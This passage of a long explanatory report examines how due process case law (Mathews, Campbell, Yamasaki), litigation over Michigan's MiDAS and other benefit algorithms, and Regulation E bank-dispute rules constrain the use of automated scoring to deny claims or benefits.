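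The formula also requires both sides to be measured in the same units. The desk could compare $2,000 with $60 because someone had put a dollar value on a wrongful denial. Powell never put one on a year without income, and judges have no agreed way to weigh that loss against the salaries of hearing officers. Powell also told courts to give "substantial weight" to programme officials' good-faith view that their procedures are fair, and the formula has no term for that deference.

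Like the desk's rule, the inequality counts only the mistakes that a hearing corrects, so it assigns no value to a hearing that never changes a result. Yet Brennan linked uninterrupted welfare to the nation's commitment to people's "dignity and well-being", and Powell agreed that the law requires some form of hearing before a person *finally* loses property. The three factors help decide when that hearing takes place and how elaborate it is, but they can't eliminate it, whereas a deferral rule skips every review whose benefit doesn't outweigh its burden.

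### Which error rate?

The lawyers in Mathews disagreed about how to measure e₀. Groups supporting Eldridge pointed out that 58.6% of people who appealed after losing at reconsideration won. The government preferred 3.3%. Powell explained in a footnote how the two figures were related. Of all decisions against recipients, 12.2% were eventually reversed, about three quarters of them at reconsideration, which typically took two months. Excluding those quick reversals lowered the rate to 3.3%.

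The choice of base could easily settle the case. Suppose a hearing before termination costs $300 on average, including benefits paid in the meantime, and corrects every mistake. (Both assumptions are invented, and the second is generous.)

| Share of terminations that are wrong | Hearing is worthwhile if a wrongful termination costs more than |
|---|---|
| 3.3% | about $9,100 |
| 12.2% | about $2,500 |
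| 58.6% | about $510 |

The right base for the reversal rate depends on who would ask for a hearing. If only people who already appealed would ask, 58.6% is the natural figure. Powell expected almost everyone to ask, because their payments would continue until the hearing, which would lower the rate toward the average for all terminations.

None of these figures is a true error rate. If they cover the same decisions, only about one termination in 18 reached a hearing, and the 3.3% figure counts all the others as correct. The figures may also overstate errors, because recipients could add new evidence at any stage. In one year, between 30% and 40% of appealed cases involved a new medical examination, so a reversal might mean only that the second official had more information than the first. Powell called the statistics relevant but "certainly not controlling".

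The opinion's most useful sentence for automated triage is Powell's statement that due process rules are shaped by the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". An agency can therefore defend a procedure with evidence about a whole class of decisions, without showing that it got every case right. But it can't use the same sentence to defend a confidence score for one person, because Powell's argument is about a class of cases rather than a prediction in one case.

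### What a general rule can settle

Carmen Campbell, a hotel maid with a bad back and high blood pressure, applied for disability benefits in 1979. To refuse her, the government had to show that she could still do other work. Until 1978 it had relied on experts who testified about suitable jobs in each case, but critics found that the experts treated similar people differently. The government then replaced them with a published grid. An official determined the claimant's physical ability, age, education and work experience, and the grid showed whether enough jobs existed for someone with that combination. The judge at Campbell's hearing decided that she could do "light work", applied the grid and found her not disabled.

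In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld Social Security's disability grid. The agency must decide what each claimant can do based on evidence at a hearing, but it can determine by rule what jobs exist in the national economy, because the answer is the same for everyone. There were about 2.3 million claims in fiscal 1981, and more than a quarter of a million needed a hearing, so the Court saw no sense in arguing about the job market each time.

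The justices accepted this use of the grid because the agency had adopted it through public rulemaking, where people could test its facts in advance, and because it applied only to claimants whom it described accurately. Someone with a limitation that the grid left out could say so and get individual consideration. But the ruling rests on the Social Security Act. The justices declined to consider Campbell's due process argument because she hadn't raised it in the lower court.

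A model could stand in for the grid in the same way. If it estimates how many jobs require heavy lifting, the agency can publish the estimate, let people challenge it, and use it in every case. But if a model predicts from Campbell's age and diagnosis that *she* can lift 20 pounds, facts about other people are being used to answer an individual question about her, however confident the prediction is.

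Campbell's own case shows how much depends on the individual part of the decision, because even a reliable lookup table can give the wrong answer when the person filling it in hasn't asked enough questions. One doctor had written, without explanation, that she could return to "light-duty work". Another said she could lift no more than 10 pounds, but light work can involve lifting up to 20. At the hearing she said that a doctor had warned her not to lift weights, and the judge asked nothing further about it. Brennan agreed that the grid was valid but criticised the judge's failure to inquire. Another judge later noticed emotional problems that the first had not explored, and the agency found her disabled from January 1981, on evidence that Brennan thought similar to that in the first case.

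### Arithmetic and honesty

In *Califano v. Yamasaki* (1979), the Supreme Court also distinguished questions that an official can decide on paper from questions that need a conversation. Social Security had paid some people too much and wanted to recover the money from their future benefits. A recipient could dispute that she had been overpaid, or ask the agency to waive the debt because she was not at fault and repayment would be unfair. The agency reviewed both kinds of request on paper and offered an oral hearing only after it had started to take the money back.

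The Court held that paper review was enough, under both the statute and the Constitution, for disputes about whether an overpayment had occurred. These disputes were mostly about computation, and many recipients had supplied the earnings figures themselves. A few might involve someone's honesty, but the Court wouldn't make the agency "sift through all requests" to find them.

Waivers were different because they required a judgment about fault, which depended on the recipient's good faith, intelligence, and physical and mental condition. The justices did not see how an official could judge these without personal contact. They wrote that written submissions were a particularly bad way to tell "a genuine hard luck story from a fabricated tall tale". So the agency had to offer an oral hearing before it took any money. The Court based this requirement on the statute, which says there "shall be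 no" recovery from people who qualify for a waiver, and left open whether the Constitution would require the same.

By then lower courts had already ordered such hearings. About 2,000 were held between January 1977 and October 1978, and 30 of them (1.5%) changed the agency's decision. The Court took this as evidence that the hearings were worthwhile. Three years earlier, a 58.6% success rate among people who appealed had not persuaded it to require the hearing Eldridge wanted. The strict wording of the overpayment statute explains part of this, but the contrast makes it unlikely that any particular error rate triggers a hearing, and the kind of question matters at least as much.

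Under Yamasaki, an agency probably needs no oral hearing before it acts on software that recalculates a benefit from earnings the recipient reported. It still has to notify her, consider any written objection and offer a hearing later. The agency can skip the earlier hearing only when the dispute is about arithmetic, which isn't always obvious from the software's output. Parkin describes a New York City system that recorded welfare recipients' appointments. Unless a caseworker entered a note that the person had attended, the computer recorded her as having *wilfully* missed the appointment, and she could lose benefits. A clerical omission therefore produced a finding of fault against the recipient, in a system that appeared only to keep records.

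There is much less support for relying on a model's confidence when the question is whether someone was honest. Suppose a model uses the papers in a waiver request to estimate a 97% chance that the recipient knew about the overpayment. Those are the same papers that the Court thought inadequate, and the estimate reflects how cases with such papers usually turn out. Processing them faster or more consistently doesn't supply what the recipient would have said if an official had asked her.

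The Court's assumption that officials judge honesty better face to face is open to doubt, because the justices cited no test of it. The hearings changed 30 decisions, but this does not show that the new decisions were right. If a careful experiment found that officials judged honesty no better in person than on paper, the accuracy argument for the hearing would be weaker, though the recipient would still have an interest in answering an accusation of bad faith.

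The agency can approve even waiver requests on paper review, without a hearing. In the later case *Yamasaki v. Schweiker*, the appeals court held that a recipient whose waiver request fails paper review is entitled to a hearing without making a further request. A model could therefore help approve clear cases on paper and send the rest to a person. Models might also weaken the Court's reason for refusing hearings in the few overpayment disputes that involve honesty. Sifting through every request by hand to find those disputes was too burdensome in 1979, but software that flags them could make it much easier.

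### Objections to balancing

Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, made the best-known criticism of Mathews soon after the decision. He argued that the three factors lack a theory of value. They count accuracy and cost, as a utilitarian would, but neglect dignity, equality and tradition, which had long been reasons for giving people a hearing. Powell's floor answers some of this criticism by guaranteeing everyone a hearing eventually. But it doesn't settle when the hearing must happen, which the balancing test is supposed to decide. A person who waits a year to tell her side to someone with power over the result has lost something even if she then loses the case, and the inequality doesn't include that loss.

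Mashaw also thought it unrealistic to expect claimants to be "prepared to fight city hall", a remark that Parkin cites. If he was right, low appeal rates are poor evidence that the original decisions were sound.

Justice Black had raised a more practical objection in *Goldberg*, that balancing gives no hint of "what tomorrow's balance will be". *Mathews* supported his objection. Two groups of people, both unable to earn, got opposite answers because the Court made different guesses about how they would manage while they waited. An agency therefore can't determine whether its automated triage is lawful just by putting its figures into the formula.

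The case for balancing is that a fixed rule could block improvements to systems that already serve people badly. Martin and colleagues report that nearly half of food assistance denials in 2022 involved a wrong decision by a person or a lack of proper notice. This is a reason to count human mistakes honestly in e₀, but it doesn't establish that automation would reduce them.

### When technology changes the balance

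Parkin uses the sequel to McCahey's case to argue that if the amount of process depends on costs and error rates, it should change when they do. In 1985 the appeals court upheld New York's freezes partly because a warning might let debtors hide their money. Fifteen years later Bernie Huggins, whose account held only disability benefits, challenged the same procedures. By then the government paid benefits electronically with a tag that identified them, so a bank could easily check for protected money before freezing an account. The trial judge felt bound by the 1985 decision and dismissed the case. In 2005 another judge in the same courthouse considered nearly the same argument and weighed the Mathews factors again. That judge found that the check would cost a "negligible" amount and let the case proceed. New York changed its law in 2008 before the court reached a final ruling. Parkin, who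 was one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, notes that the Supreme Court had not said how judges should treat changes in costs and error rates.

Lukoff applies the same reasoning to notices, which benefit agencies still send mainly by post. Poor families move often and may never see a letter. A text message also costs less than a cent, while a stamp cost 73 cents in 2024. Lukoff proposes requiring agencies to use any "reasonably available technology" to reach people. These figures strongly support the proposal as policy, but as constitutional law it goes further than the cases Lukoff cites. It could also discourage an agency from trying a new system if a successful experiment would become a legal requirement.

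The inequality can also support less process as technology changes, though both writers use such changes to argue for more. Suppose that 12 of every 100 terminations are wrong, that hearings beforehand would correct eight of them, and that each wrongful termination costs the recipient $3,000. Hearings then prevent $240 of harm per case, which justifies their cost of $150 each. If a better model cuts the mistakes to three, of which hearings would correct two, the harm prevented falls to $60 per case. That is less than a hearing costs, so the agency can argue that the hearing should wait until after the cut-off.

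The agency would need better evidence for the three mistakes than a low appeal rate, and it would still owe everyone a hearing before the loss became final. The argument is weakest for the people in Goldberg. If a wrongful termination costs $10,000 to someone who has nothing else to live on, the better model still leaves $200 of preventable harm per case. That is more than the $150 a hearing costs, so the hearing should come before the termination.

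## What have courts decided when a computer made the decision?

Officials made the decisions in the Supreme Court's benefit cases. Lower courts have since heard cases about agencies that handed some or all of that work to software. Most of the software was simpler than a modern model, using fixed rules or formulas and producing no confidence score. The rulings are still relevant to automated triage because in each case people lost something before anyone had properly examined their situation.

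How much a ruling settles depends on the stage of the case. On a *motion to dismiss*, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. At *summary judgment*, the judge looks at the evidence from both sides and decides any issues that don't need a trial. Some of the most quoted statements about computers come from rulings on motions to dismiss, before anyone had proved anything.

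### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS compared claimants' records with employers', then applied the agency's "logic trees", fixed rules for deciding who had committed fraud.

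Some of the discrepancies came from averaging wages. A dissenting judge gave an example in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, a 2023 decision of the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan. A woman draws benefits in January, then finds a job and earns $1,300 in March. MiDAS spreads her wages over the 13 weeks of the quarter, so she appears to have earned $100 a week in January while claiming to be out of work.

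The software then sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether she had intentionally given false information, and why she believed she was entitled to benefits, with eight answers to choose from. MiDAS ignored a "no" to the first question. If she ticked "I needed the money" for the second, it recorded fraud. It also recorded fraud if she didn't reply in time, usually within 10 days, and federal investigators found that most of the automatic findings came from these missed deadlines. The form didn't contain the word "fraud". Many recipients had stopped claiming years earlier and had no reason to check their accounts or tell the agency they had moved.

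Fraud requires intent, but MiDAS had no programming that could determine it. Before a fraud finding was issued, nobody had to ask the claimant what had happened. Patti Jo Cahoo, who had not answered her questionnaire, was told to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. If people didn't pay, the state took their tax refunds and part of their wages.

### How often the findings were wrong

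The usual figure for MiDAS's error rate is 93%. The Associated Press (2017) traced it to a state review of 22,427 cases out of about 53,600. The agency's final count was lower and covered more cases. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) separates findings that the computer made alone from those it passed to an investigator:

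| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Adding a person may have halved the error rate, but the agency hadn't assigned cases at random, so the ones that reached investigators may have been stronger to begin with. An error rate of 44% is still terrible for a human check. Staff could make findings with the same logic trees as the computer, and the agency's rules also misled them. By the time of its interim report on the cases with staff involvement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 findings. It blamed averaged wages for 72% of those reversals. Another 15% came after staff managed to reach the claimant and learned something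 new, which they might have learned before making the accusation.

The agency said that in most of the reversals in its final review, people had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. So MiDAS may have been considerably better at spotting overpayments than the 85% suggests. But the state was using a tool for finding discrepancies to decide whether people had intended fraud.

Few of these errors showed up in appeals. Claimants had settled 4,955 fraud cases through appeals and had not appealed another 62,784, so about 7% of the findings were contested to a conclusion. When the agency reviewed the other 93%, it reversed roughly 70% of them. Counting every unappealed finding as correct would have put the error rate at 7% or less.

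### What the Michigan rulings settled

Cahoo and four others sued agency officials and the companies that helped build MiDAS. The officials claimed *qualified immunity*, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. They argued that no earlier case had required officials to stop using a computer system because of reports that it performed badly.

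In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), three Sixth Circuit judges rejected that defence on a motion to dismiss. They reasoned that if every new technology needed its own precedent, officials could escape liability by automating conduct that was already unlawful. They also rejected the claim that the software had caused the harm, writing that "MiDAS did not create itself" and that officials enforced its findings. But the judges were assuming that the allegations were true, including the 93% error rate and the claim that people lost their benefits as soon as MiDAS recorded fraud. They dismissed the plaintiffs' equal protection claim because a bad system that applied to all claimants had not singled the plaintiffs out.

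An examiner had opened Cahoo's case, so the companies argued that the computer hadn't decided it and that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue. The district court disagreed in 2020 because staff were applying logic trees that required a finding of fraud when a claimant failed to reply. Logs can also show whether a person took part in a decision. In Kristen Mendyk's case, an agency witness thought an examiner had made the findings, but the file showed the word "batch", which marks an automatic step, beside changes made seconds apart between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

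In 2021 the same U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in another *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* opinion, found that the questionnaires did not adequately tell people they were accused of fraud. It let the claims against two supervisors proceed toward trial, but the Sixth Circuit reversed 2–1 in 2023. By then the district court had refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone affected, and only four plaintiffs were left. The state had taken their money or refused them new benefits months or years after sending notices that offered an appeal, but it had not cut off ongoing payments to any of them. The majority held that the supervisors were immune because no earlier case had clearly condemned that sequence. It did not decide whether the forms violated the Constitution.

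The dissenting judge thought the appeal was of little use to people who never saw the notice. Thousands of letters had come back undelivered, and state auditors found that over 90% of calls to the agency's helpline went unanswered. The judge also thought the loss occurred when the agency found claimants guilty, so the misleading questionnaire was the only process they got beforehand.

State courts took a different approach. In December 2014, the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. In September it decided that he had done nothing wrong and returned the money. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) held 4–3 that people in his position could seek damages from the state for violating Michigan's constitution. This too was a ruling on allegations. In a separate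 settlement, the state had already agreed to stop collecting on the automated findings and to review them. It now settled Bauserman's case for $20 million. The Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) reports the final approval, and *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, by the plaintiffs' law firm, Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni and Rivers, reports that more than 3,000 people will share the money. The agency's review had covered fraud findings against 49,910 people, but an earlier ruling had given people only six months to bring claims, starting when the state first took their money.

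None of these rulings followed a trial. MiDAS is the standard example of unconstitutional automation, and the courts criticized it harshly, but the federal damages claims against the officials in charge failed, and the claims against the state ended in a settlement.

### Cuts that nobody explained

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home. From 2011, an assessor scored each person's need for help with tasks such as eating and dressing, and software turned the scores into an annual budget. Staff could raise the budget only if the person's "health and safety" required more. Brown, Richardson and colleagues recount in *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* how a lawyer at the ACLU of Idaho began getting calls from people whose support had been cut sharply and who did not know why. Their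 case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, became a class action for more than 4,000 people.

Idaho had written to the people whose Medicaid budgets fell, but told them only that several factors might have affected the budget. Judge Winmill ruled that this "lack of specificity runs afoul of due process" (quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts*, 2014). The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2014) explains that someone who can't tell why her budget fell can't effectively challenge the cut. The judge issued an injunction covering the whole class while the case continued, and a federal appeals court upheld it in 2015. A letter reading "invalid, 0.97" would have the same flaw as Idaho's, since it gives the recipient nothing to dispute.

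In a rare case that reached a full trial, *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), people who had lost Medicaid coverage challenged Tennessee's use of a computer system to determine eligibility. A federal judge found violations of the Medicaid statute, due process and disability law. The system had ended people's coverage without properly considering every category under which they might still qualify. The notices were inadequate, and people who appealed could wait too long for a hearing. The state could have had either a person or better software check the other categories before coverage ended.

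The Arkansas case looks similar, but the court decided it on a different ground. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, had received 56 hours of paid home care a week based on a nurse's assessment. The state then switched to an algorithm that allocated hours, so the nurse could no longer set them by judging what he needed. Brown and colleagues report that his hours fell to 32 with no change in his condition. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order blocking the new method, because the state had probably failed to give the public proper notice before adopting it as a rule. A trial judge made the ban permanent the next year.

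The Contrarian's opinion piece *The Algorithm Said No* lists Arkansas's algorithm among those that courts have struck down. This is true but could mislead, because the Arkansas Supreme Court objected to how the state adopted the algorithm. The U.S. Supreme Court had upheld Social Security's disability grid partly because the public could test it in advance, and Arkansas had not given the public that chance. A state that loses on this ground can propose another algorithm and follow the correct procedure. Brown and colleagues warn that relief in such cases can be temporary.

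### Scores that nobody could check

An explanation doesn't help much if the recipient can't test it. Houston's school district rated teachers partly on how far their students' test results beat a prediction, and it could dismiss those with low scores. A private company calculated the scores and kept its formula and code secret. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal magistrate judge considered what a teacher facing dismissal could do about a wrong score. The teacher could not reproduce the score, and the district didn't check it. Even a proven mistake was hard to correct, because changing one teacher's score could change other teachers' scores.

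The judge denied the district summary judgment on this claim, so the teachers could take it to trial. The judge reasoned that the company was entitled to keep its secrets, but that the district might then have to stop using the scores for such serious decisions. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers couldn't verify.

Judges in Idaho gave claimants more access to records. In its *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho ruled that people could inspect and copy unaltered budget records, including electronic ones, but it excluded the publisher's assessment material. The state later considered a different assessment tool, whose publisher barred Medicaid recipients from seeing the manual, and asked a court to approve the restriction. The ACLU of Idaho reports that a magistrate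 judge refused, finding that withholding the manual even during appeals "defies logic".

These rulings raise the question of what an agency could usefully disclose about a language model's decision. Houston's formula gave the same result each time someone ran it on the same data, which a language model may not do. Even if an agency released the model's prompt and every document it was given, a claimant might be unable to work out why it gave 97% and not 60%. But she could check whether the documents were hers and whether the stated facts were true, which would have been enough to expose MiDAS's averaging.

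### When the method itself failed

After considering Idaho's letters, Judge Winmill turned to the formula in 2016. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) addressed both sides' requests for summary judgment. According to Brown and colleagues, the judge found that the state had built the tool on a small, unrepresentative set of data and that assessors had to record and transfer so many figures that human error was likely. He also found that the state had not made the yearly updates needed to reflect costs and had no process for checking whether the budgets met people's needs. He concluded that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*, and ordered further safeguards. The parties then negotiated a settlement.

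The Houston judge was less willing to rule on quality. The teachers also argued that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for personnel decisions, but they lost that claim at summary judgment because government may use a crude measure if it bears some reasonable relation to a legitimate aim. This is compatible with the Idaho result, since Idaho's tool set the amount of a benefit that each person was entitled to based on need, and the state could hardly show that the tool measured need at all. But an agency can't be sure whether judges will examine a model's error rate closely.

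The table sorts the main holdings by the defect that the judges identified.

| Defect | Ruling | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| No adequate notice | Michigan's questionnaires didn't convey the accusation (2021) | Summary judgment; the supervisors later won immunity |
| No adequate notice | Tennessee's termination notices (2024) | After trial |
| No individual reasons | Idaho's letters about budget cuts (2014) | Injunction while the case continued |
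| No way to check the inputs or formula | Houston's secret teacher scores (2017) | District denied summary judgment, then settled |
| No timely hearing | Michigan's alleged loss of benefits before any hearing (2019) | Motion to dismiss |
| No timely hearing | Tennessee's delayed appeals (2024) | After trial |
| Unreliable method | Idaho's budget formula (2016) | Summary judgment |

Arkansas belongs in none of these rows, because its defect was a lack of notice to the public.

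### Was automation the problem?

The judges in these cases may have objected to the secrecy and the lack of a chance to respond more than to the use of a computer. The 2023 *Cahoo* majority came close to saying this. "Technology has nothing to do with it," it wrote, adding that the result would be the same if staff had run every step of the process.

A case that involved no computer supports this reading. A lawyer named Conn had bribed a Social Security judge to approve his clients' disability claims, using reports from four doctors. Years later the agency reopened the claims and disregarded everything those doctors had written. According to Justia's *Griffith v. Commissioner of Social Security* (2018), the claimants had no opportunity to rebut the assertion that their evidence was fraudulent. They lost their benefits, sued, and won in the Sixth Circuit on due process grounds. Officials had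 treated fraud as established without hearing from the accused, roughly as MiDAS did automatically, and the same court objected to both.

Several rulings don't fit this reading well, though. Idaho's formula would have failed even with perfectly clear letters, because the budgets would still have been arbitrary. Part of the problem in Tennessee was that the system gave wrong answers about who qualified. And the *Cahoo* majority, though otherwise indifferent to technology, wrote that it "does not make sense" to let a program make fraud findings that depend on a claimant's intent. That remark didn't decide the case, but it is an objection to automating a particular kind of question, and it resembles the Supreme Court's view in *Yamasaki* that officials can't judge fault from papers alone.

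Regulators and legislators were blunter than the judges. In 2015, while MiDAS was under review, the U.S. Labor Department told Michigan that a fraud determination "may not be made by an automated system". Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer identifies.

A recent case against UnitedHealth, a private insurer, comes closest to treating the lack of a human decision-maker as a wrong in itself. The Volokh Conspiracy's *System Errors and Due Process* (2025) describes the allegation that UnitedHealth used a model with a 90% error rate to deny care to elderly patients on Medicare Advantage plans. The patients couldn't rely on due process because UnitedHealth is a private company. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because Medicare law displaced them, but let the breach of contract claims proceed. The plan documents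 had said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. If the patients prove that a model made them instead, UnitedHealth may have breached the contract even where the model was right. A bank whose account agreement promises review by an investigator could face the same argument.

The Contrarian would require that a machine "should never decide," but none of the rulings above adopts that position. The case law is closer to the view of Martin and colleagues that safeguards should increase with a system's autonomy, except that judges have been noticeably warier of letting software decide accusations of dishonesty.

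### Could a good accuracy rate replace a hearing?

None of these courts treated a measured accuracy rate as a substitute for a hearing. When error rates came up, they were a reason to require more process. The 2019 *Cahoo* judges used the alleged 93% error rate when they weighed the risk of error, one of the three *Mathews* factors. Idaho had no audit, and Houston couldn't verify its own scores. No government in these cases asked a judge to let it skip hearings because its model was well tested, so we don't know for certain how a judge would respond. In *Mathews*, the nearest precedent, the Court considered reversal rates among other factors when it let the government postpone a hearing, not skip it.

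According to evidence the state gave in *Cahoo*, MiDAS was involved in 67,740 fraud findings. If 97% of them had been right, about 2,000 would still have been wrong, each carrying a penalty of up to four times the benefits. The 2019 judges relied on older Supreme Court language calling a chance to be heard before a significant loss the "root requirement" of due process. With a 97% success rate, a court might accept a short phone call as enough of a hearing, but that accuracy wouldn't excuse sending the accusation to an address the claimant had left years before.

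The agency would also have to show that the 97% measured fraud and not just overpayment. To find out, someone would have had to ask a sample of the people MiDAS accused what they thought they were reporting.

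## Which steps of a bank dispute can Regulation E leave to a machine?

Due process rarely binds a private bank, but the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 gives bank customers some similar protections. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes the detailed rules under the act as Regulation E, along with an official commentary. A bank can automate much of the work under these rules, but they restrict how it can decide to deny a claim.

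### A disputed $600 withdrawal

Suppose a thief takes a customer's debit card and withdraws $600 from an ATM on Saturday, February 28, 2026. The customer notices on Sunday that the card is gone and phones her bank on Monday, March 2.

Her call counts as a notice of error. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*, she has to identify herself and her account, explain why she thinks there is an error and, as far as she can, give its type, date and amount. She has to report it within 60 days after the bank sends the first statement showing the withdrawal. The bank can require her to confirm the report in writing within 10 business days, but it has to start investigating promptly after the call. Sonbuchner (2025), in *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*, lists common demands that a bank can't make a condition of starting, including that she visit a branch, swear an affidavit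 before a notary, file a police report or try to settle with the merchant.

The bank's first deadline is March 16, ten business days after the call. If it can't finish by then, it generally has to give her provisional credit for the $600 plus any interest. It can hold back up to $50 if it has a reasonable basis for believing that the withdrawal was unauthorised. It must tell her about the credit within two business days and let her use the money freely during the investigation. (A bank that asked for written confirmation and never got it can skip the credit, but not the investigation.)

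Provisional credit moves the deadline to April 16, 45 days after the call. Some disputes get 90 days, including those about purchases at a shop's card terminal, transfers started abroad and transfers made within 30 days of the first deposit into an account. Her withdrawal gets only 45 days because the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors* excludes cash machines, even those inside shops, from the extension for card terminals. Software that gave every debit-card dispute 90 days would let hers run until May 31, more than six weeks late.

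If the bank decides the customer is right, it has one business day to correct the account and refund any fees it charged because of the error. It must report the result within three business days of finishing the investigation. If it decides against her, it must send a written explanation within the same three days and mention her right to copies of the documents it relied on. It must also notify her, before or after it takes back the provisional credit, and protect her for five business days. For example, if it takes the money before notifying her, it must spend those five days honouring the cheques and preauthorised payments that the credit would have covered, without charging overdraft fees.

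### Who has to prove what

If the dispute reaches court, the U.S. Code's *§ 1693g. Consumer liability* puts the burden on the bank to show that the customer authorised the withdrawal. Sonbuchner applies the same burden to the bank's own decision, so a bank that can't establish authorisation has to credit the account. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the bank should decide in the customer's favour.

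The bank's records may not contain the facts it needs to prove. The act treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the customer made it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it. Exceptions include cases where she took part in a fraud, or gave the other person her card or code and hadn't told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Records can show that somebody used the right card and PIN, but usually not who it was or whether the customer had lent them the card.

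Negligence doesn't increase a customer's liability under Regulation E, so carelessness is a poor reason to deny her claim. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Top Federal Reserve System Violations in 2024* gives the example of a customer who had written his PIN on a lost card, which an employee might wrongly think frees the bank from reimbursing him. Our customer reported the theft within two business days of discovering it, so she bears at most $50 of the loss, wherever she kept her PIN. If she had reported it later, her share could have risen to as much as $500, but only to cover losses that the bank showed an earlier report would have prevented.

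If staff wrongly denied claims from people who kept the PIN with the card, a model trained on those decisions will learn to deny such claims too. It will also look accurate and well calibrated when the bank tests it against similar decisions by the same staff. Someone who knows the liability rules would need to check the old decisions before the bank uses them for training or testing.

A 97% score wouldn't excuse a bank from investigating, even if the customer turned out to have withdrawn the money herself. The bank might argue that the score easily meets its burden of proof, because American civil courts usually ask whether a fact is more likely than not, but it would have to investigate even if it met that burden.

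### Paying without an investigation

The commentary lets the bank pay a claim based on a model's score without investigating, but the bank must conduct a reasonable investigation before denying one.

The difference makes sense if the investigation exists to protect the customer. Once she has everything she asked for, she no longer needs the investigation. The bank, which chose the model, bears the risk that the model was wrong or passes that risk to a merchant.

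The desk can therefore use its cost-based threshold of 80% confidence to pay claims, but it can't use its 97% threshold to deny them. Suppose the model sorts 1,000 claims into 600 to pay, 150 to deny and 250 to refer. The bank can pay the 600 at once, but it must investigate the other 400, including the 150 that the model rates most likely to be false.

The freedom to pay has two limits. First, it covers only payment of the full claim. A bank that is 50% sure of a customer's $600 claim can't pay $300 and close the case, because it would be denying the other $300. Second, a payment is hard to undo. Sonbuchner explains that once a bank tells a customer that a provisional credit is final, it generally can't take the money back, even if it later learns that she had authorised the transaction or that the merchant had already refunded her. A bank that uses a model to decide which claims to pay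 should therefore check for merchant refunds before it sends that notice.

### How much the bank has to look at

The bank can stop after reviewing its own records if the disputed transfer was to or from a third party and the bank has no agreement with that party for that type of transfer. The review might include information held by the bank's service providers if the bank reasonably believes that information could settle the dispute.

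A review of the bank's own records probably isn't enough for the $600 withdrawal, because it suffices only when the transfer involves a third party that has no agreement with the bank. If the thief used the bank's own machine, no third party was involved. If the machine belonged to another bank, the two banks probably have an agreement, because the commentary counts a third party's agreement to accept the card as one. The investigation might then have to include the machine's camera footage. For a purchase at a shop's terminal, the bank has to verify the information sent with the payment, for example by requesting the sales receipt.

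A model's high confidence doesn't show that the bank has investigated enough. Based on the account history, a model can rate a claim 97% likely to be invalid when the bank hasn't requested footage from another bank that would clear the customer. With the footage, that score might fall to 5%. The bank can still use the score to decide how thoroughly to investigate, because the commentary accepts that the extent of an investigation may vary with the facts. But it would have to set a minimum investigation for every denied claim, and a high score couldn't reduce that minimum to nothing.

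### What went wrong at Cash App

Cash App, an app for sending and spending money, is the clearest recent example of inadequate investigation. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) against its owner, Block, describes years of mishandled disputes. Block agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings, so no judge ruled on them.

Much of what the CFPB described was crude automation. When customers reported errors through the app, Block automatically sent them template messages. In one, Block asked for details that Regulation E doesn't require, and if a customer didn't answer, it never started or never finished the investigation. In another, Block told customers that nothing more could be done, and it closed the case without addressing the problem. Block also cleared old cases from its queue by sending bulk messages asking customers whether their problem was still unresolved.

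Block sometimes denied a claim only because the disputed payment came from a "known device", or only because the customer had paid the same recipient before. Both facts are probably good evidence that a payment was genuine. If 95% of disputed payments from known devices were genuine, a rule that denied them all would be right 95% of the time. But a thief who steals a customer's phone also pays from a known device, so the rule would almost always be wrong for customers whose phones were stolen. The bank can judge from the customer's account of what happened whether the device is good evidence in her case.

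The CFPB found that Block failed to conduct reasonable investigations because it decided claims without reviewing relevant records or reasonably considering what customers told it, and sometimes ignored their explanations altogether. A modern fraud model with hundreds of inputs would avoid part of this criticism because it wouldn't rely on one fact. But if none of those inputs came from the customer's explanation, it would have the same gap as Block's rule. The filter that Bank of America used to deny claims raises a similar problem.

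Block also left customers without the disputed money while they waited. The CFPB counted at least 153,866 claims of unauthorised card transfers that took longer than 10 business days and for which Block did not provide the required provisional credit. A computer could easily have issued these credits, since the duty to provide them depends on a date and an amount.

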